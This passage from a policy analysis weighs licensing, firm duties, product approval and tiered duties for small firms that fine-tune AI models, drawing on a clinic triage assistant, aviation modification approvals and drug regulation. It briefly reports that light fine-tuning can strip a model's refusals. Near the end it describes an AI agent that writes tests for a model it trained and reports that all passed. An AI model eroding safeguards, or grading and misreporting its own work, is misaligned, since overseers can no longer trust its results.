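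Their list of six possible duties (registration, documentation, testing, safeguards, reporting and internal policies) is useful for accidental harm too. For the contractor, documentation would mean adding its own changes to the developer's model card, not writing a new one. Testing might mean showing that the assistant still falls within the developer's safety case. If it didn't, the contractor could add safeguards, for example by training on a few dozen safety examples. An internal policy would be the least useful of the six, because the contractor is only three people who share an office.

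Requiring adapters to report problems to the original provider would fill a gap. A provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk after release, but Orrick points out that the EU's AI Act does not require people who modify a model to tell the original provider anything. If the assistant fails a heart patient, the contractor may learn of it from the clinic but have no duty to tell the provider.

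### Scaling duties to the change

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), propose that duties should grow with the extent of the modification and with the likelihood and severity of harm. They would keep the EU's one-third computing threshold but add a "consequence scan", in which the firm considers who could be affected and what might go wrong. A modifier would count as a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found a major risk. Fine-tuning a chatbot on hate speech could therefore make a firm a provider, even if it took little computing power.

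The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers use to decide which failures to tackle first. In its usual form, they score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the scores:

priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

The contractor might give "tells a heart patient to wait" 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, because only the clinic would find out. Multiplying these gives 180. Booking someone into the wrong slot might score 3 × 5 × 2, or 30. The numbers are guesses, but three booking-software developers who spent an hour arguing about them could decide to test emergencies first.

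Under the proposal, firms that make substantial modifications would have to evaluate the risks before release. Firms that make minor ones would do the scan, keep records and remain liable for harm, but would not have to test the model. Small firms could use templates and codes of conduct, but would be as liable as anyone else.

The exemption from testing is the weak point. Hacker and Holweg say that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns, yet fine-tuning one Llama model on a hundred harmless examples was enough to wreck its refusals. People can't foresee such damage by discussing it in a meeting, because it appears only when somebody runs the model. Hacker and Holweg know that small changes can cause broad misalignment, but think that fully evaluating every fine-tune would burden small firms too much. Testing the model on a few hundred requests before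 and after training would burden them much less.

They recommend this kind of comparison elsewhere in the paper, mainly to allocate blame. If only the modified model misbehaves, the modifier is responsible. To make the comparison possible, they suggest a voluntary archive of original models, backed by a new law. If a developer had not deposited a copy, courts would presume that its model was at fault, though the developer could rebut this with other evidence. This would help the contractor, which might have lost the original or never had access to it.

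*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) sets a better minimum. It recommends that adapters re-test the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, however minor, record the model's ancestry, and say which parts of the parent's safety documentation still apply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also lists re-testing after modification among its remedies. It argues that restricting open weights does not address the problem of fine-tuning, because models behind an API can lose their safeguards too.

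Most other recent proposals divide duties according to what each party controls. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also considers what each party can foresee, what it gains and what it can do. These principles can conflict. The contractor controls the transcripts but can do little to judge their effect, while the upstream developer could judge it but never sees them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same mismatch and concludes that putting the whole burden on any one party would fail.

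### Four designs for the clinic's line

A government that wanted to regulate adapters could require a licensed person to sign off on each product, put a duty on the firm, approve the product, or give everyone light duties and add heavier ones above a set level of risk. The costs below are rough estimates for each major version. They assume €400 a day for the contractor's own staff, €1,000 a day for an outside specialist and €900 for testing. They exclude the nurses' time, which every design needs.

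| Design | Who does what | Cost to the contractor | How a regulator would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed person | A licensed specialist spends five days reviewing the assistant, then signs or refuses | €5,900 | A missing signature is obvious. A careless one may come to light only after an injury. |
| Duty on the firm | The contractor tests the model before and after training, spends five days on records, and reports injuries | €2,900 | Inspections, test calls, or a complaint from the clinic about an injury the contractor never reported |
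| Product approval | The contractor spends 25 days preparing evidence, and an official assessor charges €20,000 to check it | €30,900 | The line is missing from a public register, or the model in use differs from the approved one |
| Tiered duties | Every adapter runs a basic test and updates the model card. Emergency products also need fuller testing or approval. | €500 below the line; €2,900–30,900 above it | A host can spot a missing card. Above the line, the same signs as for the other designs. |

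A licensed signatory could refuse to release a dangerous assistant, which an ordinary employee may not feel able to do. The clinic could also check a signature more easily than a set of test results. However, it would learn little from the signature if the signatory had only read the contractor's paperwork.

A duty on the firm costs half as much and applies no matter who does the work. But the contractor would be assessing its own test results, with little chance of an inspection. A weak duty on adapters alone might also encourage upstream developers to do less, as it does in Laufer and colleagues' model.

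Approval would cost more than the €20,000 the contractor was assumed to own. The firm could recover the cost if it sold the same assistant to fifty clinics, at about €620 each, but not if it built a different one for every customer. Approval therefore favours standard products from larger companies. That may be good for patients who call an emergency line, but it would be worse for a clinic with unusual needs.

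Tiered duties avoid imposing that burden on someone who fine-tunes a model to write birthday poems, but the thresholds between tiers are hard to set. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends choosing thresholds that match the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to prevent injuries, the thresholds should depend on what the product does and how many people use it, not on how much computing power went into changing it.

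Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source software project Drupal, also prefers layered responsibility. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he says he once wanted something like America's drug regulator for software. He now thinks cars are a better comparison, because a drug has a few approved uses and a general-purpose model has many. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licence to serve alcohol. The clinic's assistant, however, now has only one use, so a regulator could approve it for that use much as it would a drug.

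### How aviation approves modifications

Aviation has long dealt with people who alter somebody else's certified product. In the United States, a company needs a supplemental type certificate before making a major change to an aircraft it didn't design. According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, the certificate approves both the modification and its effect on the original design.

The FAA's *Field Approvals & Supplemental Type Certificates (STCs)* sets out the process. The FAA decides which safety rules the altered aircraft must meet, and the applicant submits its design data. FAA inspectors check that the altered aircraft matches the data. The applicant tests it on the ground and in the air, and the FAA then runs its own flight tests where needed. Afterwards, the certificate holder must report failures and supply maintenance instructions. Minor changes don't need a certificate,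 and some alterations to a single aircraft can follow simpler routes.

Anyone who combines two certified modifications must show that the combination is safe. Model builders would be wise to copy this rule, because people often merge two fine-tuned models or compress one that somebody else fine-tuned, and tests run before the change provide little information about the resulting model.

The system can fail badly. In September 1998 Swissair Flight 111 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Swissair had added an entertainment system to the aircraft. Santa Barbara Aerospace, a private company, certified it under authority delegated by the FAA, and the Swiss regulator relied on that certificate, according to the Federal Register (1999). One contractor installed the entertainment system. Another monitored the work and released each aircraft to service on the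 basis of the installer's form, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Supporting technical information A98H0003*.

FlightGlobal's *Swissair crash* reported that the FAA later found the installation did not account for the design of the aircraft's electrical system. In a smoke emergency, crews shut down non-essential power to find the source of the smoke, but CBS News explained that they could cut power to this system only by pulling a circuit breaker, a step far down the emergency checklist. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, four specialists spent about four hours on the certificate's data in the FAA's first review after the crash and still misidentified the system's power supply.

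Investigators found a damaged wire from the entertainment system near where the fire probably began, but couldn't establish that it had started the fire. Whether or not it did, the faulty approval is a useful warning, because several organisations had signed documents and no one had made sure that the added equipment suited the aircraft. The problem extended beyond Swissair. Aviation Today (2001) reported that a wider FAA review had produced 14 directives on similar cabin modifications, with four more to come.

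An assessor could make the same mistake with the clinic's assistant by checking the 4,000 transcripts carefully but never testing the trained model. Approval would be worth €30,900 only if the assessor tested the whole product, including the telephone system and the transfer to a nurse.

### How medicine approves altered drugs

Drug regulators also distinguish between small and large changes. Williams and colleagues explain that a company in the EU or UK can make a minor change to an approved medicine, such as a slight adjustment in manufacturing, by notifying the regulator. A major change, such as a significantly different formulation, needs approval first. A generic drug maker must show that its copy is equivalent to the original, and Williams and colleagues suggest that an adapter could similarly show that its model meets the original model's safety benchmarks.

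Unlike a generic drug, an adapted model is meant to do something different from the original. The contractor could reasonably show that its model still refuses as many harmful requests as the parent model. It would need a separate test for triage, because the parent model wasn't designed for that.

Compounding pharmacies are a closer match. They alter medicines for particular patients, for example by removing an ingredient the patient is allergic to. In 2012 contaminated steroid injections from a compounding pharmacy in Massachusetts caused a meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. The pharmacy had a state licence and employed licensed pharmacists, but it was shipping drugs in bulk around the country like a manufacturer. Congress responded in 2013 with a voluntary scheme in which large compounders register with the federal regulator, follow manufacturing standards and accept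 inspections. Licensing individual pharmacists had done little to protect patients once one pharmacy's mistake could affect thousands of them, and a mistake in a popular fine-tuned model can affect far more people.

Fine-tuners also retrain models repeatedly. When a company describes its retraining to regulators in advance, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests that the description include an upper limit on how often a retrained model would fall below a stated standard. Establishing a low limit takes many runs. If the contractor trained 20 copies with the same recipe and all passed, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of future copies would fail. At the $17–38 per job that Fraser and colleagues paid, those 20 runs would cost $340–760, much less than a new approval.

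### Audits and test calls

No regulator could inspect every adapter, and occasional inspections won't deter a firm with little to lose. Skipping the duty would save the contractor €2,900. If the chance of an inspection were 1%, the fine would have to exceed €290,000 to outweigh that saving. Since the contractor can't lose more than its €20,000, the regulator would have to inspect about 15% of such firms to deter them.

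Testing products from outside would be cheaper. The clinic's line answers anyone who rings, so an inspector could ring it and describe chest pain. If the assistant mishandles a share p of such calls, the chance of catching at least one mistake in n calls is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of calls produce an error, 59 test calls have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At five minutes each, the calls would take about five hours, and an automated caller could make them overnight. European market surveillance authorities can already obtain product samples under a cover identity. However, test calls don't work for products that only a company's own staff can use, and they might miss a fault that appears only in unusual conversations.

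Private auditors could examine material that outsiders can't see, such as training data and records of earlier failures. But the firm usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors and repeating a sample of their tests. It should also set the tests, because a contractor that knows little about alignment can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

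### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers could enforce safety without an inspectorate if they charged careful firms less. In the earlier example, the chance of a €300,000 injury is 5% if the contractor doesn't test and 1% if it does. An insurer would therefore need to charge €15,000 without testing and €3,000 with it, before adding its own costs and profit. The €12,000 difference would give the contractor a strong reason to test, provided it had to buy insurance and the insurer could tell a good test from a bad one.

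Many American insurers seem more interested in excluding AI from their cover. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. One of these removes cover for injuries caused by a firm's products or completed work, which the contractor would need. The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and that would include the assistant. Speakers cited in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* noted that the definitions also don't distinguish between a company's own AI tools and a service it buys. An integrator that never changes a model's weights could therefore lose its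 cover too.

Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these clauses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. The insurer Berkley had gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. But a lawyer interviewed for the article thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it, because a policy without AI cover is hard to sell to a business that uses AI every day.

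American courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer may still have to defend a customer, despite an AI exclusion, against a lawsuit that combines complaints about AI with other complaints, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. If the heart patient also complained that no nurse was available, the insurer might still have to pay for the contractor's lawyer.

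The law firm Fenwick compares these changes to the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies at first covered hacking by default, but insurers later excluded it and sold separate cover. Specialist AI policies have begun to appear. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched one that covers claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. Such an insurer has to measure how well the product worked at the start, so it might inspect products better than a government office would. For now, a law requiring the contractor to buy insurance could put it out of business, because it might not find any. European insurers write their own policies, so the contractor should ask for written confirmation that its policy covers injuries caused by AI advice.

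### Would these designs fail as software licensing did?

As with software engineers, few adapters would have a reason to get a licence unless the law required a licensed person to sign off on certain products. The law would also need to cover staff who adapt models for their own employer, or the clinic could avoid the rule by having its own technician retrain the assistant.

If the line needed approval, the clinic would insist on an approved one because it couldn't lawfully open any other. A testing duty on the firm wouldn't give the clinic the same reason to insist on tests, so an honest firm could lose the job to a cheaper one that skipped them. Requiring the clinic to see the test results before it buys would help, but the results would have to be short and comparable because nobody at the clinic can judge a technical report.

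Licensing boards also struggled to define software engineering. Approval avoids most of this difficulty, because regulators can list risky products without defining an occupation. Rules that cover every adapter need to define which changes count, since someone who adds one line to a system prompt probably shouldn't have to update a model card. The boundary between a minor and a major change may never be fully clear. Aviation regulators have been drawing it for decades, and in July 2026 a committee advising the FAA (2026) was still working on definitions in the rule for changed aircraft.

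The computing societies disagreed about whether an exam could show that someone would write safe software. Testing a product is more direct. Doctors and nurses could probably agree that an assistant must send a caller with crushing chest pain to emergency care, even if engineers never agreed on how to train it. But each use needs its own test. A good triage test can't be used to judge an assistant that screens job applicants, and the EU's standards bodies are already late.

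Borders would weaken all four designs. A government can forbid the sale of an unapproved triage line within its territory, but it can't easily make a hobbyist abroad test a model before uploading it. It is more practical to make the contractor responsible for testing whatever it downloads.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Firms that adapt the same model all inherit its mistakes, unlike engineers who write similar programs from scratch and make partly different ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a large share of public models descend from relatively few originals. Suppose 200 firms build triage assistants on a model that tends to obey plausible instructions to delay urgent help. Even with a competent signatory at each firm, all 200 might miss the fault, or all might find it and pay separately to fix it.

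A shared parent model also offers a central point of control, which the software engineering profession never had. An API owner can correct the fault for all 200 firms once one of them reports it. With open weights, a regulator could at least issue a single warning about every product built on that model, much as the FAA does for an aircraft type. The warning would work only if adapters had recorded which model they started from, and fewer than a third of the public models in the audit described earlier had a parent listed. Recording the parent takes a minute and may be the most valuable of the light duties.

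Shared faults make insurance harder. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 assistants, each with a 1% chance of causing a €300,000 claim in a year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, costing €3 million, and will very rarely see more than twenty. If every assistant is built on the same parent model and they all fail together, the expected cost is still €3 million, but there is a 1% chance of paying €300 million. An insurer might sensibly refuse to cover them even if every contractor had tested its product.

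AI agents have also changed who does the adapting. The contractor can now hand its transcripts to an agent and ask for a triage assistant. The agent may choose the training method, write the code, run the tests and report that everything passed. It is then unclear whose competence a licence would certify. The contractor's employee may not understand the agent's choices, and the agent's maker knows nothing about the clinic. The agent itself has no career that losing a licence would harm, and its maker may replace it next month.

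A licensed person could supervise the agent, as a senior doctor supervises a junior one, but couldn't review fifty versions it had trained overnight. The useful skills would be specifying what safe triage looks like and recognising a suspicious result. An experienced nurse might do both better than a programmer, so a licence that tested knowledge of training methods could select the wrong people.

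Duties on the firm or the product apply no matter who did the work, and AI agents will probably make them easier to meet. An agent can run the same tests before and after training and fill in the model card. A careful toolmaker could make this the default, and better tools have improved software more than codes of ethics have. But an agent that trains a model and then writes the tests for it is checking its own work. The contractor should ask the clinic's nurses to write some emergency cases and keep them where the agent can't see them.
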